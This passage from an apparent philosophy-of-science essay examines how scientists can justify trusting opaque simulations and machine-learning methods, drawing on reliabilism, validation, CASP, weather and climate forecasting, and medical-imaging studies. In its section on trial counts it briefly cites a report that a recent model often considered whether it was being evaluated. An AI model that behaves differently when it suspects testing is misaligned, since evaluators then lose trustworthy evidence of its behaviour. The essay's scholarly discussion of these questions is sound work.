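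Symons and Alvarado (2019), in *Epistemic Entitlements and the Practice of Computer Simulation*, reject this extension. Burge's argument about proofs depends on the computer being a "transparent conveyor", which passes on a result's mathematical support without requiring support of another kind. They argue that simulations do not meet this condition. A simulation also depends on approximations, hand-tuned values and hardware, and people need empirical evidence that these work.

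Symons and Alvarado also doubt that the credentials of a simulation's makers are enough reason to trust it. People who trust the rules of arithmetic still want evidence that a particular person calculates well, and they should want the same evidence about a machine. People also cannot assume that a complex simulation works, because its parts, or the way they fit together, are often new and untested. An account of trust should also explain how a scientist who relies on an opaque simulation differs from a believer who relies on a mechanical oracle. Symons and Alvarado think trust in a simulation should rest on empirical evidence, good engineering practice and established theory.

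These objections are strongest for new methods. A forecaster who uses a well-tested model every day doesn't have to repeat the tests each morning, and entitlement may explain why. But somebody had to run those tests. Entitlement therefore seems to limit how much checking each user has to do, but it doesn't show that a method needs no evaluation. Machine learning also lacks part of the support that Symons and Alvarado ask for, because there is no established theory of what a network's weights should be. People therefore have to rely more on empirical evidence and good engineering.

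### Ratti's account of control

Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, asks how much control scientists have over machine learning, rather than whether they can follow every step. He adapts the idea from debates about autonomous weapons, where philosophers have asked what it takes for people to be meaningfully in control. In science, he argues, control has two conditions:

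- *Tracking*: a method or instrument must respond to the standards that scientists in the field accept.
- *Tracing*: at least one scientist must be able to explain, by those standards, how it works or how it reached its result.

Ratti's example is the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a laboratory technique for copying DNA. Biologists can make sure that each stage meets current standards (tracking) and can explain how the stages led to the final result (tracing). Both conditions come in degrees, so control does too. Control makes it easier to notice when a method works badly, but does not guarantee that it works well.

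Machine learning can fail both conditions. A network may learn to separate images of cancer from other images by using non-medical information in the image files. Researchers call this a shortcut, and Ratti considers it a failure of tracking because the network is not responding to anything doctors would count as a sign of cancer. An adversarial attack lowers a network's performance by changing a few pixels, perhaps too slightly for a person to see. Such attacks are hard to anticipate because nobody can trace how the network processes an image.

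Ratti uses these conditions to restate Humphreys's worry. A neural network has its own perspective on its subject matter, and scientists keep control only if they can translate this perspective into the terms of their field. Opacity hinders this translation. In psychiatry, for example, researchers traditionally choose which features of a brain scan a model will use, such as the thickness of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. A network can instead construct its own features, which may have no clear meaning for a psychiatrist.

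#### Opacity and the goals of science

Ratti first replies that opacity causes problems for only some scientific goals. In cancer genomics, the study of genetic changes in tumours, one goal is to explain how a cancer develops. Biologists usually want to know the mechanism, meaning which molecules are involved, what they do and how their activities fit together. Ratti argues that researchers cannot get such an explanation from a high-performing machine learning model. These models tend to perform better with more features, but each added feature makes it harder to see how the parts are organised.

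Another goal is to sort tumours into molecular types, which does not require the model's internal relations to match a biological mechanism. Researchers can check whether the model's classes fit clinical and laboratory measurements and pick out stable conditions. Ratti concludes that models can meet the tracking condition for classification, though not for explanation. His conclusion contradicts the sceptical argument's claim that every evaluation requires examining a method's inner workings.

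Shortcuts weaken this reply. A classifier that relies on a label printed on a hospital's scans may agree almost perfectly with the hospital's laboratory results, as long as the label is correlated with the disease. By Ratti's own standard it fails to track the disease, but comparing its outputs with those results would not reveal the failure. Researchers would have to test it on scans from elsewhere or examine its internal workings. Classification still requires less insight into a model than explanation does, but agreement with a set of measurements is not always enough to validate a classifier.

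#### Human choices in building a model

Ratti's second reply is that a machine learning system is more than its internal representations. People define the problem, collect and clean the data, choose how to train and test the model, and decide how to use it. These choices reflect what they value, including *cognitive values*, which are standards for good science such as accuracy and economy.

A value may also be too vague to apply until someone specifies it. Researchers who want a model to use few computing resources have to decide whether to count running time, the number of calculations or the number of passes through the training data. Accuracy needs specifying too. *Precision* (P) is the share of a classifier's positive results that are correct, and *recall* (R) is the share of real positives that it finds. One common score combines them as

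F<sub>β</sub> = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R),

where a larger β gives more weight to recall. Suppose that classifier A has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 for tumours, while classifier B has a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.9. The choice of β decides which is better:

| Weight chosen | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 (favours precision) | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| β = 1 (equal weight) | 0.72 | 0.72 |
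| β = 2 (favours recall) | 0.64 | 0.82 |

The right β depends on whether it is worse to miss a tumour or to alarm a healthy patient, which no calculation can settle. Values can also conflict. Researchers who want medical data to represent the whole population may need less complete records from areas with poor health services, and then have to decide how much data quality to give up. Ratti argues that such judgements put people back at the centre of science and give them at least partial control.

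This reply shows that people influence what a model is for and how they will judge it, but not that they know how it achieves its score. Researchers who choose β = 2 know that the selected classifier will miss relatively few tumours, but they can't learn from that choice which parts of an image it uses. The developers' choices did not prevent ECMWF's AIFS from predicting negative rainfall, but their control over the design let them correct the error.

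#### How the tools influence the goals

Ratti concedes that technologies also influence the people who use them. To use a technology successfully, people must adapt to its requirements and strengths, and he calls this its *normativity*. Molecular biologists have traditionally looked for mechanisms. Machine learning is much better at prediction and classification than at finding them, so biologists who adopt it have a reason to pursue those goals instead. They still apply standards, but the tool has partly determined which ones. Ratti concludes that human control can only be partial and recommends caution in using these tools.

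The concession weakens his first reply. If opacity interferes only with explanation, biologists can avoid the problem by asking for classifications instead. But if the tools themselves encourage biologists to make that switch, opacity may seem harmless partly because fewer people are looking for explanations. How much this matters depends on whether understanding is itself an aim of science.

### When AI also makes the design choices

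Ratti's case for human control depends on people making most of the design choices. He notes that this is already changing for features, which networks increasingly construct during training. AI systems can also write the code for an experiment, and could choose the data, the model and the measure of success. Such a project would be closer to Humphreys's automated scenario.

The reply about scientific goals still partly holds. Scientists can compare a tumour classification with laboratory measurements even if an AI system designed the classifier. The comparison is much less informative if the same system also chose the measurements and the score. In the example above, a system that reported only a score of 0.82 could have obtained it with either classifier by choosing a suitable β. To interpret the score, a person needs to know which β the system used and have some reason to accept that choice.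 People therefore need to set the test themselves, or at least review it independently.

The reply about human choices is more vulnerable, because people lose some of the control that Ratti describes each time they hand over a choice. However, design choices are usually easier to inspect than weights. A statistician can read and dispute a line of code such as "β = 2", and a list of the hospitals that supplied the data is equally clear. An automated project could remain fairly easy to trace if it recorded its choices in this form and people had time to review them.

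Time may be the limiting factor. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each choice can assess about 50 in a working day. If an AI system makes 10,000 choices in a project, reviewing them all would take about 200 working days, even if each one were simple. Simulation raised the same problem of volume, which here applies to research design. Reviewers could concentrate on the choices most likely to affect the result, but they would need a trustworthy way to identify them.

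People could also keep control of the goals and leave everything else to the machine. A hospital might ask only for a test that misses fewer than 2% of tumours, and then check the finished test on its own patients. This would preserve some tracking and almost no tracing, so by Ratti's definition people would have weaker control, but still some. His replies therefore work best for the hybrid scenario and are much less reassuring as science approaches the automated one.

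### Concepts that people cannot form

Some methods may use concepts that the human mind cannot form at all. This would be a more serious problem than those discussed so far, in which people lack the time or means to interpret a method, because even good documentation would not help. Alvarado and Humphreys, whom Ratti quotes, asked whether some of the representations in such systems are "permanently unknowable".

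Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, develops the general form of this worry. He compares people with a paramecium, a single-celled organism that cannot answer questions about physics or even conceive of what a question is. He asks whether people might similarly lack ideas that are essential to understanding reality. Such a lack would differ from ordinary ignorance. Nobody will ever know how many cells a particular dinosaur had, but everyone can understand what the number would mean.

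Wolpert gives several reasons to think that people have such limits. Brains use a lot of energy, so evolution should have favoured only the mental abilities that our ancestors needed. Human working memory, for example, holds only about seven items. He also makes a statistical argument, which he admits is crude. Every other species lacks the abilities needed to understand reality fully, so humans probably do too. Under Laplace's law of succession, if all *n* cases so far have had some feature, the chance that the next will have it is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). With a billion other species, the chance that humans are the exception would be about one in a billion.

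The statistical argument is weak because it applies to humans only if they are a typical species in their capacity for science and mathematics, and they are the only species known to have developed advanced forms of either. The argument from evolution is more plausible, but it does not show which concepts humans lack or whether any AI system has them.

Wolpert also observes that all human mathematics, like human language, consists of finite strings of symbols. He suspects that this reflects the limits of people rather than the nature of reality. An ant that could describe the world only through scent trails might similarly think it lucky that scent trails were enough. But a neural network's weights, too, are a finite list of numbers, each with a finite number of digits, so this argument gives no reason to think that today's networks have escaped the limit. They may well have concepts that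 can be written down but are too complicated for a person to hold in mind, such as a pattern that depends on 10,000 features at once.

Human experts cannot always explain their judgements either. A doctor may recognise an illness at a glance without being able to say how, and patients often have good reason to trust the diagnosis. People can therefore rely on some judgements that nobody can explain. But doctors can question each other, and they have similar bodies, similar training and mostly the same concepts, which helps them guess where a colleague is likely to go wrong. They have much less basis for guessing where a neural network will go wrong.

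If some methods use concepts that people cannot form, premise 1 will always be true of those methods, and interpretability cannot fully solve the problem. People may still be able to evaluate such a method if they can understand its output. For example, a weather model might use quantities that no meteorologist could ever grasp and still predict 20 millimetres of rain in Destin on Tuesday, which anyone with a rain gauge can check. Evaluation would be much harder if the output itself involved concepts that people could not form, because they would not know what would make it correct.

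Wolpert suggests that humanity's successors, which may include AI systems, could have a wider range of concepts than people do, and that people could ask them what lies beyond human understanding. People might be able to read the reply, but they could not check it by examining concepts they lack, so they would need some other reason to believe it.

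## Judging a method by its reliability

People often trust a method because it has usually been right, even when they cannot follow how it works. Hurricane forecasters use the DeepMind model for this reason, and doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. Those who defend this kind of trust against the sceptical argument reject premise 3. They hold that people can evaluate a method by its results, without examining its steps.

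### From reliable processes to reliable computers

The response draws on *process reliabilism*, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979. On this theory, a belief is justified if it results from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Durán and Formanek quote Goldman's comparison with an espresso machine. A good cup is more likely to be followed by another if the machine is reliable, since a faulty machine may have made the first one by luck.

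"Reliable" can describe how often a method has been right or how often it would be right. In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) prefers the second meaning, following the philosopher William Alston, for whom a reliable method "would usually deliver favorable results over an appropriate range of cases". A new espresso machine can be reliable in this sense before it has made any coffee. A machine's record is evidence of its reliability, but other evidence can count too, such as the quality of its parts.

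According to computational reliabilism, which applies Goldman's theory to computers, a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable. Goldman did not require believers to know that their methods are reliable. Durán and Formanek agree that a researcher can gain knowledge from a reliable simulation without first proving that it is reliable. But they add that anyone who *claims* that a method is reliable must be able to give reasons. Otherwise, they argue, the theory could not explain the effort scientists put into testing their simulations.

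The reasons for judging a method reliable depend on other methods, which must be reliable too. Schelling's model of segregation, for example, starts from a random arrangement of squares. If the computer's random number generator produces hidden patterns, the result may be worthless even if the rest of the program works well. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of checks ends. That is a gap in the theory, but a laboratory that tests a thermometer against a better one faces the same question.

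### Four sources of evidence

Durán and Formanek describe four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable. They regard *verification and validation* as stronger than expert opinion. Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares the results with measurements of the real system. Researchers often want to use a simulation in conditions nobody has measured, so they also have to estimate how accurate it will be there and decide whether that is accurate enough.

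*Robustness analysis* tests whether a result depends on the details of a particular model. Researchers build several models with different structures, look for a result they all produce, and then look for the shared feature that produces it. Marco Ajelli and colleagues did this with two simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts. The other divided the population into areas linked by travel and assumed that people within an area mixed evenly. The simulations agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but in the second it affected 5% to 10% more of the population. The researchers attributed this difference to the assumption of even mixing. The predicted timing was therefore more robust than the predicted size.

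Agreement between models is weaker evidence when the models have a lot in common. Ajelli and colleagues gave both simulations the same starting conditions, so a mistake in those conditions could have skewed the results of both in the same way.

A *history of successes and failures* also helps people judge a method's reliability, because programmers tend to keep techniques that have worked and abandon those that have not. Durán gives the example of Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software errors led to overdoses. Its makers had tested the software poorly, its error messages were cryptic, and the machine had no backup safety mechanism. Failures like this one changed how programmers write and test code. However, a technique with a good history in one field may not work in another.

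The last source is *expert knowledge*. Experts choose a simulation's assumptions and judge whether its results are plausible. Durán and Formanek consider this weak evidence on its own, because experts can be idiosyncratic. It is even weaker when a method outperforms the experts.

These sources apply unevenly to neural networks. People have no independent solution against which to verify a network's calculations, so they rely heavily on validation, especially accuracy scores.

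### A face classifier with a high score

Accuracy scores can be misleading. In *Automated Inference on Criminality using Face Images*, Wu and Zhang (2016) trained a neural network to distinguish "criminals" from "non-criminals" using photographs of 1,856 people. According to Durán, about 1,120 of them had no convictions, and the rest were convicted criminals or wanted by the police. The network achieved an AUC of 0.954.

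AUC, or "area under the curve", measures how well a classifier ranks cases. An AUC of 0.954 means that if someone picks one face at random from each group, the network will give the "criminal" face the higher score about 95% of the time. Durán takes the figure to mean that the network classified about 95% of faces correctly, but that would be its accuracy, which *The Criminality From Face Illusion* (2020) quotes as 89.51%.

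As a further check, Wu and Zhang retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, and its accuracy fell to 48%, about as good as tossing a coin. This suggests that the high scores depended on the original labels. Three other types of classifier also performed well on the photographs, and changing the network's design made little difference. Wu and Zhang concluded that they had established "the validity of automated face-induced inference on criminality".

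But these checks could not detect the most serious problem. *The Criminality From Face Illusion* attributes such high scores to poor experimental design, in which the two sets of photographs differed in ways unrelated to crime. If one set came from police files and the other from the internet, for example, the network could label each photograph by recognizing its source. Accuracy would still fall to about 50% with random labels, because they would remove the link between source and label. The agreement between the four classifiers does not rule out this problem either, because they all learned from the same photographs and could all have used the same irrelevant difference.

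Even a sound classifier's "criminal" labels would be much less reliable outside the study, where criminals are rarer. Suppose it correctly identifies 90% of criminals and 90% of non-criminals. In a group where 40% are criminals, as in Wu and Zhang's photographs, about 86% of the people it labels "criminal" would be criminals. In a population where 1% are criminals, only about 8% would be.

Durán mainly objects that the network has no connection with what researchers know about crime, including its social and psychological causes and the laws that define it. He adds that a high score does not make a model true. Ptolemy's model of the planets, for example, predicted their positions well but misdescribed how they move. Developers can also raise a score by choosing convenient data and settings. Durán (2025) calls work of this kind "just a bunch of data analysis" in a preprint of the chapter *Beyond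 transparency*.

Lack of theory cannot be the whole problem, however, because forecasters have good reason to trust ECMWF's AIFS, which learned from weather records with few built-in physical rules. The more important difference is the *reference standard*, the answers taken as correct when someone scores a method. ECMWF can compare a forecast of rain with the rain that fell, whereas Wu and Zhang compared their network's outputs with labels that depended on the decisions of police and courts, and some people who commit crimes are never caught. Knowing how those labels came about would have helped them design a fairer test. Theory may therefore be most useful here for deciding what the test should measure and which other explanations it should rule out.

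### Three types of indicator

In his 2026 chapter, Durán extends computational reliabilism to machine learning. He calls the evidence *reliability indicators* and divides them into three types:

- *Technical performance* includes accuracy, error rates, the handling of data and how well a method copes with new conditions. It covers most of the earlier sources, including validation.
- *Computer-based scientific practice* concerns how well the method incorporates scientific concepts, theories and expert knowledge.
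- *Social construction of reliability* concerns how scientists and other communities test, debate, and accept or reject the method and its results.

The face classifier did well only on technical performance. Durán contrasts it with BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data for possible drugs. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used BenevolentAI to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment. The system used established knowledge about how genes, diseases and drugs are related. Other scientists then warned that baricitinib could weaken patients' defences against other viruses, which would be especially dangerous for people with poor immunity. This debate helped establish which patients the recommendation was suitable for, which neither the system's technical performance nor its scientific basis had done.

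Durán argues that good technical performance is necessary but not sufficient for judging a method reliable, and that no other single indicator is sufficient either. He leaves open how much weight each indicator should have and what to do when they conflict, so two scientists could agree about every indicator and still disagree about whether to trust the method. The theory is therefore more useful for deciding what to investigate than for reaching a verdict. Social acceptance needs particular care because a community can share a mistake. It is better evidence when critics have had the data and a chance to find errors.

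### Proteins, weather and climate

How much a method's track record shows about its reliability depends on how soon people learn the right answers, how many they learn, and whether the method could have had access to them beforehand. Protein-structure prediction, weather forecasting and climate projection differ in all three respects.

#### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which strongly affects what the protein does. Since 1994, researchers have tested methods for predicting these shapes in a contest held every two years, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). The organisers find proteins whose structures laboratories are about to determine, and publish only the amino acid sequences. Entrants submit their predictions before the structures become public, so the answers cannot have been in a model's training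 data. According to CASP (2026), independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structures. Assessors may not compete in the part of the contest they judge.

These contests have recorded rapid progress. In 2020, many predictions for single proteins were about as accurate as experiments, and in 2022 accuracy rose sharply for complexes, in which several molecules fit together. The 2024 round, CASP16, received more than 120,000 predictions for over 150 targets, and its results suggested that progress had levelled off. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* describes predicting the fold of a single protein domain, a section that folds as a unit, as "nearly solved". For each target, at least some entrants predicted the fold correctly. *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction* (Abriata and Dal Peraro, 2025)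 reports that irregular regions and the effects of mutations remain difficult to predict.

Structures that include antibodies are harder to predict. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that the best group succeeded on just over 60% of targets in which an antibody binds to another molecule. It also reports that the leading groups' advantage shrank when assessors counted only the first prediction each group submitted, rather than its best one. The first prediction matters more in practice, because a biologist without the experimental structure cannot tell which of several predictions is best.

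The prediction round of CASP17 ended in September 2026, and the results came out at a conference in Rome at the end of November. Mao and Yang (2026) wrote about them for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*. They say that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs and selects from the structures they produce. These rankings show that the system did better than its competitors, but not how often it was right, which a biologist needs to know before relying on a predicted antibody structure.

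Many systems also estimate the accuracy of each prediction, and CASP has found these estimates consistently reliable for proteins. Users can therefore set aside the doubtful predictions. However, the contest can include only proteins whose structures laboratories manage to determine.

#### Weather forecasts

Weather forecasters can check their predictions within days, and they have new ones to check every day. They compare predictions with measurements from weather stations, balloons and satellites, and can score a learned model and a physics-based one on the same days. ECMWF's learned model, AIFS, has beaten leading physics-based models on many measures, and its experimental six-week model matches the physics-based system after the first week.

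Forecasters still have to choose what to score. A common measure is the root-mean-square error,

RMSE = √[((f<sub>1</sub> − o<sub>1</sub>)² + … + (f<sub>n</sub> − o<sub>n</sub>)²) / n],

where each f is a forecast and each o is the matching observation. Suppose that one model's temperature forecasts are wrong by 1 degree on each of four days, while another's are perfect on three days and wrong by 2 degrees on the fourth. Both have an RMSE of 1 degree, but a fruit grower whose crop can survive an error of 1 degree and not 2 would much prefer the first model.

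The measure can also reward forecasts of weather that will not happen. If no rain and 40 millimetres of rain are equally likely, a forecast of 20 millimetres has the lowest expected squared error, even though it is certain to be wrong. Training a network to minimise squared error therefore pushes it towards such intermediate forecasts, so people who care about heavy rain need to score it separately.

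#### Climate projections

A climate projection for 2100 cannot be fully checked until then. The HadCM3 study mentioned earlier predicted a sea-level rise of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100, and only about a third of that period has passed. Checking the projection against the rise so far is also complicated, because it assumes a particular level of emissions. If actual emissions differ, an error in the predicted sea level may come from that assumption rather than from the model.

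Researchers can also test a model against records of the past climate. This is less convincing than a blind test if they used the same records to adjust the model. Future conditions may also have no close match in those records. Durán and Formanek accept that, because data are scarce, climate science has to rely more on expert knowledge than on validation, even though they consider expert knowledge weak on its own. They deny that this justifies lower standards. Climate scientists also have well-tested physics and can compare different models, which gives them better grounds for predicting that seas will rise than for predicting an exact figure such as 0.44 metres.

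| | Protein structures | Weather forecasts | Century-long climate projections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until the answer | Usually months | Days or weeks | Decades |
| Number of answers | Over 150 targets in the 2024 contest | New ones every day | One complete outcome per century |
| Could the method have seen the answers? | No, if the structures are unpublished | No, for real forecasts | Often, in tests on past climate |
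| Main weakness of the record | Few hard targets of some types | Average scores can hide rare errors | Little direct evidence about the distant future |

Computational reliabilism therefore supports learned models much better in some fields than in others. Within a few years, scientists can build up enough of a record to justify trusting a learned weather model. They could not do this for a learned model that predicted the climate of 2100, and they would have little other reason to trust it if it lacked built-in physics.

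### Mr Truetemp

Some philosophers deny that reliability is enough for knowledge. In 1990 Keith Lehrer imagined a man called Mr Truetemp. A surgeon has secretly implanted in his head a device that measures the temperature and gives him accurate beliefs about it. Mr Truetemp correctly thinks that it is 104 degrees Fahrenheit, but he has no idea why he thinks so and has never checked such beliefs against a thermometer. Lehrer concluded that he does not *know* the temperature, because he has no reason to think that his belief is correct.

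A strict process reliabilist could reply that Mr Truetemp does know the temperature, and that the case seems strange only because the device is unfamiliar. Most people cannot explain how their eyes work either. But they have plenty of evidence that their eyesight is usually accurate, while Mr Truetemp has no such evidence about his temperature beliefs.

Under Durán and Formanek's version, Mr Truetemp's belief seems to count as justified because it comes from a reliable process. However, they also require reasons for any claim that a process is reliable, and he could not defend such a claim. This requirement makes their theory useful for science, where researchers have to convince other people as well as form beliefs themselves.

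Suppose Mr Truetemp now compares his beliefs about the temperature with a thermometer on 300 days and finds that they are always right to within a degree. He still doesn't know how he does it, but he has a good reason to trust the next belief. Lehrer's case is therefore an objection to relying on a method without evidence, and a much weaker objection to relying on an opaque method with a good record, as hurricane forecasters do.

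### Which cases should count?

If Mr Truetemp made all 300 comparisons outdoors, they would tell him little about whether the device works in a sauna. Alston's definition raises the same problem, because it mentions "an appropriate range of cases" without saying which range is appropriate. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) quotes the philosopher Stefan Buijsman's argument that nobody can say how reliable a process is without a way to determine this range.

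A method's measured reliability can depend heavily on which cases are counted. Suppose a system predicts 98% of 900 single proteins correctly but only 40% of 100 antibody complexes. Its overall success rate of 92.2% would mislead someone who designs antibodies, because the system is wrong on 60% of the antibody complexes.

Narrowing the range of cases used to judge a method does not always help. If the range contains only the case at hand, the method is either 100% or 0% reliable, depending on whether it is right. A forecaster who looked only at October hurricanes that approached the Florida Panhandle would have a highly relevant sample, but it might be too small to support any conclusion. A wider range provides more data, but the added cases may be less relevant.

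A sensible approach is to start from the intended use and divide the cases by features likely to affect performance. Forecasters have reason to separate storm tracks from storm strength, because the DeepMind model predicted the track of Isaias better than its strength. Finding the right features takes knowledge of the subject, and often of how the method fails. Finding them is harder with a neural network, which may depend on a feature that nobody has thought to separate.

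Place can be one of these features. In the preprint, Durán describes IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, as only *locally* reliable. It succeeded in the United States, but only a fraction of its recommendations matched the judgements of local doctors in South Korea and Denmark.

### Rare but serious errors

A method can be right almost all the time and still occasionally make a disastrous mistake. In a 2020 talk, Humphreys argued that such mistakes, which he called "statistically insignificant but serious errors", are a problem for reliabilism. They are too rare to change the method's success rate noticeably, but he thought even one could be enough to stop people from treating the method as a source of knowledge. Durán gives the example of a face recognition system that has identified many suspects correctly and then places an innocent person at the scene of a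 crime.

He also discusses the European rocket Ariane 5, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds into a 1996 flight. Its navigation software failed to convert a number that represented the rocket's horizontal velocity, because the number exceeded 32,767, the largest value the new format could hold. Engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4, where it had worked well, without properly checking that it suited the new rocket's flight path.

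#### Durán's reply

Durán accepts that Humphreys has identified a real challenge, but thinks that reliabilists can meet it by responding differently to different types of error.

Some errors are random, such as those caused by a brief hardware fault. Durán calls these *epistemic bad luck* and argues that they need not count against an otherwise reliable method. People can check whether an error is random by running the program again under similar conditions. If independent runs repeat the same serious error, it is probably systematic.

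Systematic errors need other responses, and Durán links them to faults in the indicators that people relied on:

- An indicator may be *inadequate* because conditions have changed. A face recognition system tested on uncovered faces may fail when people wear masks. People should then suspend their trust in it for masked faces, but they can go on trusting it in the original conditions.
- An indicator may be *incorrect*, as when Wu and Zhang treated facial measurements as a sound basis for identifying criminals. People should replace it once a better indicator becomes available.
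- An indicator may be *missing*. NarxCare, a system that assesses patients' risk of drug misuse, wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were under her name. Nobody had checked whether the system could distinguish such cases. Durán looks to scrutiny by doctors and other communities to find gaps like this, and acknowledges that it partly returns people to the centre of evaluation.

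Repeating a run to test for bad luck has limited use with neural networks. Many of them always give the same output for the same input, so almost any mistake will recur and count as systematic. Repeating the run also doesn't help when the first error has already destroyed the Ariane 5 rocket. Durán agrees that repetition is not always possible or reasonable, and he instead treats Ariane 5 as a case of an incorrect indicator.

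The other responses are more useful, but they mostly tell people how to revise their trust after an error is found. Someone deciding whether to launch a rocket needs to know beforehand how likely a serious error is. Durán concedes that his conditions probably will not cover every case.

#### Reliability and the cost of mistakes

Humphreys's conclusion also seems too strong if it means that a single serious error always makes a method unreliable. Few doctors or scientific instruments would meet that standard. Durán points out that baricitinib's dangers for people with poor immunity do not make BenevolentAI unreliable for everyone else.

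People may do better to judge a method's reliability separately from whether they should act on its results. Suppose method A is wrong in 5% of cases, and each error costs £1. Method B is wrong in only one case in 10,000, but each error costs £10,000. B is 500 times less likely to be wrong, but its errors cost an average of £1 per case, compared with 5 pence for A. Someone could reasonably have more confidence in each of B's results and still prefer to use A.

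Humphreys is therefore right that people cannot judge whether to rely on a method from its success rate alone. They also need to know how bad its errors are and how often the worst ones occur. That frequency is very hard to measure.

### How many successful trials are enough?

Suppose that a method has passed n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this happening is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Statisticians can find the largest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with the clean record by setting this probability to 5%:

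(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

If a method has no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate, p, satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, people can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%, because a method with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of producing that record.

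The number of trials grows quickly as the acceptable failure rate falls:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at one trial a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | About 30 | 1 month |
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | 10 months |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 8 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 | 820 years |

If a method succeeds in all of n independent trials, the upper 95% confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. A method that predicted all of 150 protein targets correctly could therefore still have a failure rate of up to 2%. That may be good enough for choosing which experiment to do next, but not for a system that could kill someone each time it failed. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 470,000 trials instead of 300,000.

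The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. Weather forecasts for consecutive days often concern the same weather system, and forecasts for neighbouring towns can fail together. If 300 daily forecasts covered only 60 separate weather situations, the limit would be nearer 5% than 1%. Named Atlantic storms are more clearly separate from one another, but an average year has only about 14. Collecting 300 would take more than 20 years, and by then forecasters would probably have replaced the model several times.

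The trials must also resemble the cases in which people will use the method. More successful Ariane 4 flights would not have revealed the fault in Ariane 5's software, because Ariane 4 did not reach the velocities that caused the failure. A record can also mislead if a system behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a recent model often considered whether it was being evaluated.

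Developers can run 300,000 trials on a computer fairly quickly, but someone has to supply the correct answers. If an expert needed one minute per case, supplying them would take 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work. Artificial cases with known answers take less work, but they may leave out whatever causes failures in real use.

For very rare failures, people therefore need evidence other than a clean record. No number of successful flights on Ariane 4 could have shown that the software would work on Ariane 5. Durán notes that formal verification, a mathematical check of the program, would have found the error. Engineers needed only to compare the largest velocity Ariane 5 could produce with the largest number the software could hold.

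## Validating medical AI that outperforms clinicians

Developers often score medical AI against doctors' answers, so a system that reads scans better than those doctors will sometimes have correct answers marked wrong. This problem disappears when the correct answer comes from a source other than a doctor's judgement. Some of the clearest examples are tasks that doctors cannot do at all.

### Tasks that clinicians cannot do

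In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a neural network on photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. They mainly wanted to predict the risk of heart disease, but the network could also tell men's eyes from women's, with an AUC of 0.97 (0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking). Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, call this "previously inconceivable to those who spent their careers looking at retinas". The patients' records gave their sex, so the researchers could check the network's answers without an eye specialist.

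Korot and colleagues, who are clinicians, then trained a network without writing any code. It correctly classified 86.5% of new photographs from UK Biobank, the research collection it was trained on. Accuracy fell to 78.6% on 252 photographs taken with a different camera at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. Most of the fall came from diseased eyes. Accuracy was 85.4% when the fovea, the centre of the retina, was healthy and 69.4% when it was not. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) reported an AUC of only 0.80 in a mixed population of eye patients.

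Researchers have since worked out part of what such networks may detect. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues used a network to suggest differences between male and female retinas, and tests supported five of them. In men, for example, the blood vessels were longer and had more branches, and the area around the optic disc was darker. The researchers then taught these features to 26 ophthalmologists, who had previously done no better than chance at telling male from female retinas. After the training, they did much better.

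This result is encouraging because people learned to do something that at first only a machine could do. But the five features may not explain Poplin's AUC of 0.97, because the network behind them was much weaker. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, gives that network's AUC as 0.73. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* still describes the features behind the best predictions as elusive.

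#### Race in X-rays

The second example has worried doctors more. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, which radiologists generally believed was impossible. On chest X-rays from hospitals outside the training data, the networks achieved AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99.

Gichoya and colleagues tested several explanations for how AI models could predict patients' race from medical images. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses reached at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached about 0.65. Removing the information about bone density made almost no difference. One ninth of an image was usually enough to predict race, and even images shrunk to four pixels by four contained some information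 about it. The researchers could not identify any feature that accounted for the result.

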